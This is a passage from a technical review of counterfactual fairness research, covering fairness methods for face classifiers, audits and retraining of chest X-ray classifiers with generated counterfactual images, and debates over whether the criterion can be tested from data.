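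Accuracy fell by 2.45 points, and the share of photographs that the classifier got wrong rose by more than half, from 4.5% to 6.9%. With a much smaller μ of 0.1, accuracy was 94.13%, the disparity was 3.03% and the gap was 14.45 points. Dropping the pairing penalty gave similar figures. These are test results, so using them to choose a setting would overstate the method's performance, but they suggest that nearly the same fairness is possible with an accuracy loss of about 1.4 points.

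Changing the teacher gave the clearest support for the role of G. Using the pairing model as the teacher raised the student's gap on CelebA from 13.2 to 34.5 points. On CIFAR-10B, teachers that responded less to contrast produced students with smaller gaps.

### Methods aimed at group fairness

The team also tested methods designed to equalise error rates. These methods need each person's sex but no counterfactual images. Reweighting gives more weight to rare combinations, such as blond men. LBC repeatedly adjusts the weights according to the measured gap. MFD penalises differences between the features that the network computes for men and for women.

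| Method | Accuracy, CelebA | Disparity, CelebA | Gap, CelebA | Accuracy, LFW | Disparity, LFW | Gap, LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95.5 | 10.3 | 47.1 | 90.9 | 18.1 | 7.7 |
| Reweighting | 95.2 | 5.5 | 24.2 | 90.9 | 18.7 | 6.9 |
| LBC | 94.9 | 6.2 | 22.6 | 90.7 | 15.8 | 3.6 |
| MFD | 94.4 | 4.6 | 19.0 | 90.5 | 16.1 | 2.2 |
| LBC with pairing | 95.1 | 4.7 | 22.8 | 89.9 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
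| MFD with augmentation | 93.8 | 3.9 | 14.4 | 89.9 | 19.4 | 2.5 |
| Distillation | 93.1 | 4.4 | 13.2 | 89.3 | 7.9 | 1.9 |

On CelebA, all three group methods in the table cut counterfactual disparity by about 40 to 55%. The paper describes their effect on this disparity as minimal, which is true of LFW but not of CelebA. Counterfactual and group fairness mostly improved together on CelebA. Reweighting, for example, roughly halved both the disparity and the gap between groups, and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points.

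The LFW results better illustrate the difference between group and counterfactual fairness. MFD reduced the gap between groups to 2.2 points, but editing the person's sex still changed 16% of its predictions. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in group averages, as in the clinical flip tests.

Distillation had the smallest average gap on both face datasets, but only narrowly on CelebA. MFD with augmentation was 0.7 points more accurate there, and its gap was about one point larger, a difference well within the variation between runs. LBC with pairing had a larger gap than distillation but almost the same disparity, and it lost 0.4 points of accuracy compared with distillation's 2.5. A developer who cares most about accuracy might reasonably prefer LBC with pairing.

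Alavi later tested other methods on the same blond-hair task and measured accuracy in the group that the classifier classified least accurately. The baseline scored 44.8%. Two methods that use group labels, GroupDRO and deep feature reweighting, scored 87.6% and 89.9%. An automated system that proposes its own image edits scored 42.8%, but this is weak evidence about training on good counterfactuals, because the system's checks rejected the direct gender edit in one run and every edit in the other two. Alavi did not measure counterfactual disparity.

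### How the choice of models limits the measured loss

Jung and colleagues trained each method at many settings and considered only versions with at least 98% of the baseline's accuracy. Among these, they chose the version with the lowest disparity on validation data for each counterfactual method, and the one with the smallest gap for each group method. On CelebA the accuracy floor was 93.6%, so a method that followed the rule could lose at most about 1.9 points. The losses in the tables are small partly because of this rule, and they do not show how much accuracy a model would lose under full counterfactual fairness.

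Two of the CelebA results, distillation at 93.1% and LASSI at 91.1%, are below the floor anyway. LASSI, which trains a network to treat similar individuals alike, also barely reduced the disparity. A model can meet the floor on validation data and miss it on test data, which may explain the distillation result, but LASSI's shortfall is large for that explanation.

The selection rule also affects the comparison between the two kinds of fairness. The team chose the pairing model for its low disparity, regardless of its gap. A slightly weaker penalty might have balanced the two better.

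### Unchecked edits in the training data

Nobody checked the edited training images. The same editor produced the test images from the same instructions, and the students who checked those rejected about two thirds of the CelebA edits. The share of bad edits may have been different in the training images, because the paper says the settings used to edit them kept each image closer to the original.

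Bad edits could be especially harmful under a pairing penalty. If the editor darkens a blond woman's hair while making her look male, the penalty trains the classifier to give blond and dark hair the same answer. In Alavi's bird experiment, when 10% of the edits swapped in the wrong type of bird but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with a consistency penalty and 96.9% without it. Bad edits may therefore be a second reason why pairing did worse than augmentation on CelebA, besides greater reliance on hair length.

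Jung and colleagues tested distillation, but not pairing, on CIFAR-10B with deliberately spoiled training pairs. With 60% of the pairs spoiled, the disparity stayed near 3% and accuracy did not fall. The gap doubled from 7.3 to 14.9 points, but was still far below the baseline's 27.5.

Because InstructPix2Pix edited both the training and test images, a network may learn to ignore the traces this editor leaves, which would reduce its measured disparity for reasons unrelated to sex. Some of the baseline's disparity may also be a response to these traces, because the team compared each edited face with the real photograph, whereas Dash and colleagues used a reconstruction. Testing the trained classifiers on another editor's images would help to settle this, but later researchers do not appear to have done so, or to have used or disputed either benchmark.

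Newer image-editing models would still need human checks. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, tested six recent models on celebrity photographs, including some from CelebA. The models made about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions, and more on men than on women. Several turned hair brown when asked only for a bob cut, which would invalidate a test of blond-hair detection. The exact rate of unrequested changes is uncertain because the automated system that counted them agreed with human labels only 80% of the time.

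In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked three open image editors to show people in different jobs or circumstances. Automated judges found lighter skin in 62 to 71% of the results, although no instruction had mentioned skin. The rate was 72 to 75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for white people. Human raters saw smaller changes but also found differences between racial groups. Neither study tested edits that change a person's sex, so the error rates for those edits could be higher or lower.

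## Chest X-ray classifiers audited and retrained

A chest X-ray classifier usually receives only the image, so an auditor has no recorded race or sex to flip, but the image still carries this information. In *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, a study of bias in such classifiers, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to distinguish two racial groups from the X-ray alone, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. People cannot do this, and nobody knows exactly which features the networks use. They may respond to anatomy, or to differences in imaging that happen to correlate with race.

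This makes edited X-rays much harder to check than edited faces. For the face benchmarks, researchers listed ten features that could change with sex, and students rejected the bad edits. Nobody can write such a list for race in an X-ray. A radiologist can see whether an edited image still shows fluid around the lungs, but not whether its racial signal has changed. Researchers therefore use other classifiers to assess the edits. *Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Evaluation of Causal Generative Models* describes this as one of the most practical options for real data. It also warns that simpler measures, which compare the edited image with the original, often favour edits that change almost nothing.

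### A statistical test on generated X-rays

Ma and colleagues assume that two independent sources produce an image x. One is the sensitive attribute a, here the patient's self-reported race. The other, z, is everything else, such as anatomy, disease and imaging conditions:

x = g(a, z)

A counterfactual image keeps z and changes a. A classifier passes the test if, for any given z, its expected prediction is the same for every race. The test has four steps:

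1. An autoencoder compresses the X-ray into a code of 8,192 numbers.
2. A second network shifts the code in a direction that removes information about race.
3. A diffusion model generates images from the shifted code, one for each of three groups (Asian, Black and white).
4. The classifier labels the images, and a paired t-test checks whether its predictions depend on race.

Diffusion involves random noise, which could make two images of the same patient differ for reasons unrelated to race. The team therefore used fewer steps and a fifth of the usual noise.

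Let m(a, z) be the classifier's average prediction for race a, and m̄(z) its average over all races. The proof behind the test uses the quantity

D = E[ ( m(a, z) − m̄(z) )² ]

which is zero only if race never affects the prediction. Squaring the differences prevents opposite changes from cancelling, as they can in the averages of clinical flip tests. If changing race moves the predicted probability of disease from 40% to 60% for half of the patients and from 60% to 40% for the rest, D is 0.01.

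The formula printed in the paper's algorithm does not match this proof. It adds up the terms for the three races without averaging them, so even a perfectly fair classifier would appear to fail. The reported results are too selective to have come from this formula, so the team's software presumably uses a different version.

### What the detection rates measure

The team applied the test to simulated data and to two large public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The X-ray classifiers detected five conditions, including an enlarged heart and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The table gives the share of classifiers that failed the test, averaged over diagnostic tasks.

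| Data | Classifiers | Failed, among biased | Failed, among least biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1,000 | 96.1% | 22.0% |
| CheXpert | 100 | 96.3% | 15.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 100 | 95.7% | 14.7% |

The team wrote the simulation's equations so that A affected the inputs but not the outcome. They could therefore calculate how much each classifier actually depended on A.

Ma and colleagues trained ten ordinary network designs on each X-ray dataset, without deliberately introducing bias, and saved ten versions of each design. They sorted the 100 classifiers by expected counterfactual accuracy, roughly the share of cases in which race makes no difference to the prediction. They counted classifiers scoring below 0.8 as biased and the rest as the least biased.

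A "false alarm" therefore occurs when a classifier with a score of at least 0.8 fails the test. Such a classifier may still respond to race in up to a fifth of cases, so some of these alarms are probably correct. With enough images, a t-test will also detect very small effects, so a higher failure rate among these classifiers could reflect a larger test set.

A more serious weakness of the detection rates is that the team calculated the score for X-ray classifiers from the same kind of generated images that they used in the test. If the generator changes something besides race, both the score and the test will count the classifier's response to that change as racial bias. The rates of 96.3% and 95.7% therefore show that the test agrees with the score, but they provide little evidence that either is right about real patients. The simulation is better evidence, though simulated numbers are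 much easier to separate into a and z than X-rays are.

Tests of demographic parity and of equal true positive rates agreed less well with the score, unsurprisingly, since they measure group differences and the score measures a counterfactual property. In all ten designs and on both datasets, the classifiers' AUROC for an enlarged heart was 0.04 to 0.10 higher for white patients than for Black patients.

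Ma and colleagues also checked the generated images with a separate classifier, which recognised the intended race in 89 to 94% of them. Other networks distinguished real X-rays from generated ones with AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.58. New networks could hardly recover race from the shifted codes, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55. This last result is surprising because the paper gives the length of the shift as 0.001, which is tiny for a code of 8,192 numbers unless the numbers are very small.

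None of these checks measured whether the disease stayed the same when race changed. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty generator could make the test reject a fair classifier or accept an unfair one, and they recommend that radiologists examine the images.

### Edits that also change the disease

The assumption that a and z are independent is unlikely to hold in hospital data. If the Black patients in a dataset are younger on average, a generator that changes race may also change age. Kim and colleagues raised a similar objection to the Stanford autoencoder.

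Image generators can make unintended changes even when the causal graph rules them out. *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation* (Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues, 2024) studied generators trained on MIMIC-CXR with a graph in which age, sex, race and pleural effusion all affect the image. Under this graph, changing the patient's sex should not change the effusion, but Xia and colleagues found that it could also alter the signs of disease, as if sex caused the effusion. They call this attribute amplification.

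Xia and colleagues trace the amplification to a common training technique. To make edits visible, developers fine-tune the generator until a classifier recognises the requested attributes in its images. The targets are usually hard labels, either yes or no. An X-ray with a faint effusion then has the target "yes", so the generator can improve its training score by making the effusion more obvious, even when the requested edit concerns only sex. Replacing the hard labels with soft ones, which are probabilities, greatly reduced the amplification, and the requested edits remained effective.

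Diffusion models can also change attributes that should stay the same during an edit. Developers often strengthen edits with a technique called guidance, which can cause this fault because it applies the same strength to every attribute. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* uses the causal graph to set a separate strength for each attribute, which reduced unwanted changes in ordinary and medical images.

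These faults are smaller in recent generators, but they persist. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods, including its own, RadCF, on a public X-ray dataset. The table shows the results of changing the patient's sex with each method, measured with separate classifiers.

| Generator | Sex changed as intended | Effusion label unchanged |
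|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 98.1% | 66.5% |
| Diffusion model | 74.3% | 85.4% |
| Flow model on full images | 81.8% | 88.7% |
| RadCF | 96.4% | 80.7% |

The methods that changed sex most reliably also changed the effusion label most often. Some of the disagreements between the judge and the effusion label are the judge's errors, but probably only a small part. When the hierarchical autoencoder's age edits barely altered the images, the judge matched the label 95.8% of the time.

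As with edited faces, such errors can look like bias. If RadCF really added or removed an effusion in 19% of its sex edits, a perfect effusion detector that ignored sex would appear to have a counterfactual disparity of 19%.

### Detecting a bias that researchers planted

Xing and colleagues tested whether edited X-rays can expose a bias of known strength. They used the direction of the X-ray beam instead of a sensitive attribute. Patients who can stand are usually X-rayed from back to front, while very ill patients often lie down and are X-rayed from front to back, so a classifier can use the direction as a clue to illness.

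RadCF uses a flow model, which turns noise into an image along a reversible path. To edit a real X-ray, it recovers the noise behind the image (abduction), changes the view label (action) and runs the path forwards again (prediction). Trained on CheXpert and then adapted with 5% of another hospital's X-rays, the generator changed the view correctly in 99.3% of cases, compared with 68.4% for a generator trained from scratch on the same 5%.

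The team trained ten effusion classifiers on data with increasingly strong artificial links between X-ray view and effusion. When they changed the view in test images, the predicted effusion changed 11% of the time with no artificial link, rising to 47% with the strongest. AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten, so ordinary accuracy tests on similarly biased data would have revealed little of this problem.

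This is stronger evidence for auditing with edited images than the results of Ma and colleagues, because the researchers controlled the bias and the audit results changed with it. The rate of 11% with no artificial link may include editing errors as well as real sensitivity to the view. This kind of audit is therefore better for comparing classifiers than for proving that one is fair. Race is also harder to edit than the view, which visibly changes the size and position of structures in the image.

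### Synthetic patients for group audits

Generated X-rays can also help when test sets contain too few patients from small groups. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a diffusion model that represents age, sex and race separately, so the model can generate X-rays for combinations that are rare or missing in its training data, such as Asian men over 80.

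The team used these synthetic images to audit one classifier trained on real MIMIC-CXR data and compared the results with those from a larger held-out set of real patients. For the nine rarest combinations of age, sex and race, the ordinary test set contained only 6 to 47 images per combination, and its AUROC estimates were wrong by 0.074 on average. The synthetic images reduced this error to 0.023. For the nine most common combinations, real images gave better estimates, with an error of 0.010 compared with 0.038 for synthetic images.

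For Asian women aged 60 to 80, the small sample in the ordinary test set gave a misleadingly high AUROC of 0.878. The larger reference set gave 0.783, and the synthetic images gave 0.777.

Synthetic audits were less reliable for underdiagnosis, the share of diseased patients whom the classifier labels as having no finding. The CompDiff estimate was off by 9.7 percentage points overall, which could hide or exaggerate a serious difference between groups. All these results come from a single classifier.

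Two radiologists rated images that CompDiff generated for combinations absent from its training data. The images averaged 4.17 out of 5 for realistic anatomy, compared with 4.92 for real X-rays. When a real image was among the choices, the radiologists picked it as the most realistic in 11 of 12 cases. They judged anatomy and disease but did not assess whether the images had the right racial signal.

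These synthetic patients have no real counterparts, so the audits measure group fairness and not counterfactual fairness.

### Masking the signs of sex in an X-ray

Tian, He and colleagues (2024), in *SPARC*, try to make a classifier fairer without generating any counterfactual images. They use path-specific fairness, with a causal graph in which sex can affect the X-ray by two routes:

- **Through disease.** Some diseases are more common in one sex, and they show up in the image. The classifier may use this route.
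- **Directly.** Sex affects the image in ways unrelated to the disease, such as the outline of the breasts. The classifier may not use this route.

Earlier path-specific methods estimate the probability of each possible record under each value of A, which is impractical for an image with tens of thousands of pixels. Tian and colleagues replace this with a condition on the image:

I(A; X | Y) = 0

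Here I is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable carries about another. The condition requires that the image X carry no information about A among patients with the same diagnosis Y. It fails if a network can distinguish men with pneumonia from women with pneumonia. Tian and colleagues prove that meeting the condition removes the direct effect of A and guarantees equalized odds.

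To approach this condition, they train two networks against each other. A generator produces a mask, a pattern of small changes to add to the X-ray. A discriminator receives the masked image and the diagnosis, and tries to guess the patient's sex. The generator minimises

I(Â; A) − α H(Â) − β I(Ŷ; Y)

where Â is the guessed sex and Ŷ the classifier's diagnosis. The first term rewards the generator for hiding sex. The second, H, measures the uncertainty of the guess. It stops the generator from making the discriminator consistently wrong, which would still reveal sex to anyone who reversed the answer. The third rewards correct diagnoses. The classifier itself stays fixed while the mask generator trains.

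The next table compares SPARC with the baseline and four other methods. The gap is the difference in true positive rates between men and women, in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy, MIMIC-CXR | AUROC, MIMIC-CXR | Gap, MIMIC-CXR | Accuracy, CheXpert | AUROC, CheXpert | Gap, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 85.5% | 0.639 | 5.1 | 85.9% | 0.659 | 5.1 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 83.9% | 0.620 | 4.6 | 84.5% | 0.638 | 3.4 |
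| Fairness-aware perturbation | 83.1% | 0.611 | 4.0 | 83.5% | 0.626 | 2.9 |
| Balanced subsampling | 84.0% | 0.620 | 4.8 | 85.0% | 0.643 | 3.7 |
| GroupDRO | 83.2% | 0.615 | 2.9 | 83.6% | 0.628 | 1.9 |
| SPARC | 84.3% | 0.621 | 2.0 | 85.8% | 0.650 | 1.0 |

SPARC had the smallest gap and the highest accuracy of the five fairness methods on both datasets. It also narrowed the gap in positive predictions from 6.3 to 3.5 points on MIMIC-CXR and from 8.9 to 1.2 on CheXpert. When A was age, split at 60, the true positive gap fell from 4.7 to 1.6 points on MIMIC-CXR and from 4.7 to 0.9 on CheXpert.

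The loss of accuracy looks small partly because the baseline is weak. Its AUROC of 0.639 is only 0.139 above chance, and on MIMIC-CXR the mask removed about an eighth of that margin. The loss also depends heavily on β. In separate runs on MIMIC-CXR, a β of 0 reduced the gap to 1.1 points but lowered the AUROC to 0.547. A β of 4 gave an AUROC of 0.648 and a gap of 7.6 points, both higher than the baseline's.

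The CheXpert results are also uncertain because Tian and colleagues report conflicting figures. Their main results, for which they say they chose a mask strength of 0.2, show a gap of 1.0 points and an accuracy of 85.8%. Their comparison of mask strengths shows a gap of 3.5 points and an accuracy of 84.6% at the same setting. If the 3.5-point gap is correct, GroupDRO has a smaller gap than their method. For MIMIC-CXR, the main results and the comparison agree.

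All these X-ray scores are group measures. Tian and colleagues calculated the direct effect of A only in a simulation and did not compare predictions for real and counterfactual images. They prove that meeting the condition implies equalized odds, but the converse does not follow. On the LFW face benchmark, a small gap between the sexes coexisted with many changed predictions.

The condition can also require hiding information that a doctor would want. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (Ferrante and Echeveste, 2024) points out that groups with poorer access to care tend to seek help later, when their disease is more severe. If women in a dataset had more advanced pneumonia than men, severity would reveal sex among patients with the same diagnosis. A mask that met the condition would have to hide this difference in severity, because the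 label records only whether pneumonia is present.

Ferrante and Echeveste also warn about levelling down, where a method closes a gap by making predictions worse for the group that was previously served better. The SPARC tables give only averages and gaps, so they do not rule this out. Average accuracy fell on both datasets, so predictions became less accurate for at least one sex.

### Adding counterfactual images to the training data

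A developer can also retrain the classifier on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. In the experiment with artificial links between view and effusion, Xing and colleagues added copies of the training images with the view changed. Under the strongest link, changing the view altered 59.3% of the classifier's predictions before retraining and 11.5% after. Neither duplicating images of the rarer combinations of view and effusion nor cropping and rotating images at random kept the share of altered predictions low at every level of bias. As in the Stanford study, the same generator produced the images for training and for the final test, so the result may overstate the benefit.

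Many developers make such images without a causal model. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, tested whether a causal graph helps, using three versions of one generator:

- The **deterministic** version changes one attribute and keeps the recorded values of all the others, much like an attribute flip.
- The **undirected** version also updates any attribute that is correlated with the changed one.
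- The **causal** version updates only the effects of the changed attribute.

Their graph for CheXpert has arrows from age to effusion, from age to lung volume, and from effusion to lung volume. Sex is not connected to any of them. Patients with an effusion had an average age of 63.1, compared with 58.7 for patients without one. The team acknowledge that this difference does not prove that age causes effusions, but they cite clinical evidence for the arrow from age to effusion.

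When a generator removes an effusion, the patient's apparent age should stay the same, because under the graph an effusion does not affect age. The apparent age was off by 3.5 years in the deterministic version, 3.8 in the causal one and 9.7 in the undirected one. The undirected generator had learned that healthy patients tend to be younger, so it also made the patient look younger.

In every version, changing lung volume sometimes changed the effusion too, which should not happen under the graph because effusion affects lung volume and not the reverse. The effusion changed in about 31% of images from the deterministic and causal versions and in 56% from the undirected one.

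To test counterfactual images as training data, the team selected CheXpert data in which most men were healthy and most women had an effusion. For each real image, they generated a counterfactual that changed the disease but kept the patient's sex, which reversed the proportions. This weakens the false link between sex and disease, though a counterfactual fairness audit would change the sex and keep the disease. For comparison, the team also generated images of new patients with the same reversed proportions.

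They trained effusion classifiers on the combined data and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital. Only 10% of the CheXpert images had labels. The table shows the gap in performance between the sexes and the gap in AUROC between the best and worst of five age groups.

| Images added to the biased data | Accuracy | AUROC | Sex gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 0.873 | 0.021 | 0.087 |
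| Counterfactual, deterministic | 75.2% | 0.891 | 0.020 | 0.062 |
| Counterfactual, undirected | 76.5% | 0.894 | 0.020 | 0.077 |
| Counterfactual, causal | 76.4% | 0.897 | 0.019 | 0.067 |
| New patients, deterministic | 74.9% | 0.892 | 0.019 | 0.055 |
| New patients, undirected | 76.4% | 0.890 | 0.019 | 0.070 |
| New patients, causal | 76.0% | 0.892 | 0.020 | 0.052 |

Every method raised accuracy and narrowed both gaps. Accuracy could rise because the training data contained a false link that the test data did not, as in Anthis and Veitch's experiments.

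The causal graph made a modest difference. Causal counterfactuals had the highest AUROC by 0.003, and the sex gap hardly varied between methods. The undirected version did worst on the age gap, probably because it strengthened the link between old age and disease. The deterministic version, which needs no graph, did about as well as the causal one. New patients reduced the age gap more than edited copies of real patients did.

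The graph helped more when labels were scarce. On CheXpert test images, the average AUROC across 21 combinations of bias and label availability was 0.789 without generated images, 0.798 with deterministic counterfactuals, 0.815 with undirected ones and 0.817 with causal ones. When all the men in the training data were healthy and all the women had an effusion, even causal counterfactuals raised AUROC only from 0.503 to 0.527. Such data contain no examples of effusion in men for a generator to learn from.

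A wrong causal graph can remove the causal version's advantage. The team tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits, for which they knew the true equations. When they reversed the graph's arrows, the causal version did as badly on each edit as the worse of the other two versions. They advise developers who are unsure of the graph to consider a non-causal version.

Like SPARC, this study measured fairness between groups and did not count how many predictions change when a patient's sex changes. The same is true of much research on other medical images. Tian and colleagues cite a study that used generated retinal photographs to reduce differences in diagnosis between people with light and dark skin, and Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas cite similar research on skin lesions. Classifiers trained on retinal photographs generated by CompDiff had a smaller equalized-odds gap between age groups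 than classifiers trained on images from a standard text-based generator (0.28 compared with 0.39), but a lower AUROC (0.61 compared with 0.66).

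## Disputes over whether the criterion can be tested

Most studies so far have scored their models on counterfactual patients or images from the same causal model or generator they used in training. Researchers disagree about whether a more independent test is possible. They dispute how much we can learn about counterfactuals from data, whether a simple group statistic would be an adequate substitute, and whether it makes sense to speak of changing a person's race or sex at all.

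### Causal models that fit the same data

A causal quantity is identified if the available data and the stated assumptions fix a single value for it. Counterfactual fairness usually fails this requirement. Suppose a blood test comes back high for half of the patients with A = 0 and half of those with A = 1, and a risk model flags everyone with a high result. U and V are unrelated background factors, each equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Three causal models fit these facts:

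| Causal model | Result is high under A = 0 if | Result is high under A = 1 if | Flags that change with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | U = 1 | U = 1 | 0% |
| Unrelated causes | U = 1 | V = 1 | 50% |
| Reversal | U = 1 | U = 0 | 100% |

As with the two lab score equations, no dataset or experiment could tell these causal models apart. The risk model is perfectly fair if the first causal model is true, but its prediction changes for every patient if the last one is true.

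*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), a survey by Plečko and Bareinboim, proves that observational data cannot show whether counterfactual fairness holds, even if the analyst knows the full causal graph and there are no hidden common causes. Plečko and Bareinboim question whether anyone can use the criterion to detect bias in practice.

Silva does not dispute the mathematics. He points out that the original paper already described the untestable parts of a causal model as conjectures, which researchers should revise when new data contradict them. He also notes that even the statistician Philip Dawid, who called counterfactual assumptions metaphysical, accepts some uses of them.

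### Hidden common causes

Researchers can still ask how badly a fair predictor would fail if a particular assumption were wrong. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, did this for hidden common causes of the features:

1. Fit a causal model with no hidden common causes, and train a Level 3 predictor on its error terms.
2. Fit a second causal model in which the error terms may be correlated, up to a chosen limit.
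3. Use the second model to generate each person's counterfactual record, and apply the predictor to it.
4. Find the permitted correlations that make the average squared change in predictions largest.

Experts then judge whether correlations that strong are plausible.

In the law-school data, with race as A, unfairness jumped as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and climbed again near 1. It always stayed below the unfairness of two ordinary regressions, one with race as an input and one without. The pattern was similar in a 2014 survey of UK National Health Service staff, where the team predicted health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation.

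The comparison with ordinary regressions is weaker than it looks, because the team measured how far the regressions' predictions were from the fair predictor's, not how much they changed for a counterfactual person.

The hidden causes in this analysis also link only the features to each other, which may do little harm. Suppose A raises college grades by 1 point and does not affect the entrance exam, but family support raises both. A student with A = 0 has a grade error term of 2, a grade of 2 and an exam score of 1.5. An analyst who overlooks family support might fit the equation

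exam = 0.5 × grade − 0.5 × A + error

This equation is causally wrong because grades do not affect the exam. It gives the student an exam error of 0.5. If A had been 1, the grade would have been 3 and the exam score still 1.5, so the equation would again give an error of 0.5. The grade error would not change either, so a predictor that uses the two error terms is fair despite the mistake. Some of the unfairness in the experiments may therefore come from how the team fitted the equations, and the team suspects that a slight misfit caused the initial jump.

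Hidden causes that involve A are a more serious problem. In the lab score example, where X = U + 2A, suppose that patients with A = 1 are older and that age raises their average U by 1. A regression would then estimate the effect of A as 3 instead of 2. The patient with A = 1 and X = 7 would get a residual of 4, while the counterfactual patient, with A = 0 and X = 5, would get a residual of 5.

*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) studies direct, indirect and spurious effects when there are hidden causes of this kind. The data identify these effects if the only hidden causes link A to the background variables. If hidden causes also link A to the clinical record or the outcome, the data only narrow the effects to a range.

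### Who gets into the data

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, object to the assumption that the protected attribute A is independent of the background variables. For law-school applicants, this assumption implies that if the men who applied had been born female, they would have had the same grades and test scores as the women who applied. But some of those men might then never have applied, or even gone to college.

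Birth sex is close to random in the whole population, so the assumption might hold there, but it can still fail in a dataset that includes only some people. Suppose a dataset includes 80% of the men in the population and 40% of the women. For the assumption to hold in the data, a woman's chance of inclusion would have to be twice as high if she were a man. A woman who was certain to be included would then need a 200% chance as a man, which is impossible.

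Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic found this contradiction in Adult, a census dataset that fairness researchers often use. Women appear in it at 0.475 times the rate of men, but it includes everyone in the census who met fixed conditions on income and working hours. Therefore, no causal model with independent background variables can give the right counterfactuals for sex in these data. A predictor built on such a model would guarantee only demographic parity.

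The same concern applies to hospital records. The Stanford study included only adults who stayed more than 24 hours, and sex may affect who is admitted. Passing the test would not remove the concern, because the test detects only extreme cases.

Silva agrees with Fawkes and colleagues that selection matters but rejects one of their examples, in which a disability halves the time a student can study. They argue that a counterfactually fair predictor would treat an exceptional disabled applicant as average. Silva replies that the predictor can use the scores each applicant would have had with and without the disability. Suppose two applicants both score 160, but the disabled one would have scored 168 without the disability and the other would have scored 152 with it. A predictor that averages each person's two scores gives the disabled applicant 164 and the other 156, so its output reflects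 the disabled applicant's ability.

This reply works only if the causal model includes the 8-point drop in score that the disability causes. If only exceptional disabled students apply, the two groups of applicants may have the same average score. A model fitted to those applicants' data would estimate no effect and give both applicants 160, which is the failure that Fawkes and colleagues describe.

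### What bounds can show

Instead of choosing one causal model, an analyst can report the range of answers that all the plausible ones give. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of patients flagged when A is 0 and 1. If A shares no hidden causes with the model's inputs, elementary probability gives

|p₁ − p₀| ≤ share of flags that change with A ≤ min( p₀ + p₁, 2 − p₀ − p₁ )

If a model flags 20% of one group and 30% of the other, between 10% and 50% of people would get a different result if their group were changed. For a rarer alarm, with rates of 2% and 3%, the range is 1% to 5%. A lower limit above zero can prove a model unfair. Without further assumptions, group rates cannot prove a useful model fair, because the upper limit is zero only when the model gives everyone the same answer.

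*PC-Fairness* (2019) extends this idea to path-specific effects. It bounds each effect by searching over every causal model that reproduces the data. The upper and lower bounds are equal when the effect is identifiable from the data.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, applied a related method to COMPAS, the risk score for American defendants. They divided the gap in high scores (above 5 out of 10) into three effects. The table gives 95% intervals in percentage points, with signs chosen so that the effects add up to the gap.

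| Comparison | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other defendants | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Over 30 and under 30 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Men and women | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

For age and sex, several intervals are too wide to be useful. For race, the zeros come from the causal graph, which an algorithm estimated from the data with some human guidance. This graph has no causal path from race to the score, so the entire gap counts as spurious. Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS satisfies the original criterion for race, although they still regard the spurious effect as unfair. In their own study of Florida defendants, Plečko and Bareinboim instead let race affect prior offences.

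Each interval covers 95% of the causal models that the team's sampling method drew, so it is not a worst-case range, and it depends partly on how the method weights models that fit the data equally well.

Group criteria have a similar weakness when the data are flawed. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) checked 14 standard fairness datasets for unreliable outcome labels, people missing from the data, and policies that affect the outcome, and found at least one of these problems in every dataset. A model trained to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult data could violate it by the largest possible amount if 5% of people had wrong labels and another 5% were missing. Demographic parity was the most robust criterion, partly because it does not use outcome labels.

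Better data can narrow the range. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) uses data from before and after a treatment became available to derive bounds on inequity without assuming a limit on how strong hidden causes are.

### Whether demographic parity is an adequate substitute

Testing counterfactual fairness with a statistic that anyone can compute would avoid much of this difficulty. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that demographic parity is such a test. They offer two proofs, assuming that the latent variables U are independent of the protected attribute A.

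If a predictor is counterfactually fair, changing the protected attribute A does not change the distribution of any person's prediction. Because the background variables U have the same distribution in every group, averaging over the people in each group gives the same distribution of predictions, so the predictor satisfies demographic parity.

For the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and call its output U. U is independent of A by the definition of parity. A second predictor that just outputs U does not use A, so they count it as counterfactually fair.

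Silva accepts the first proof for simple causal graphs but rejects the second, because labeling a formula's output U does not make it a background cause. In the blood test example, the flags satisfy demographic parity. The second proof would set U equal to the flag and assume that A cannot change it, but that is true only under the "no effect" model.

The two sides differ over who chooses the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter allow themselves to build any model around a given predictor, and they acknowledge that the equivalence can fail once someone has specified the model. Silva asks whether the predictor is fair under the model that describes the world. Silva's question is the relevant one for a hospital, because an analyst's choice of model does not change what would have happened to a patient.

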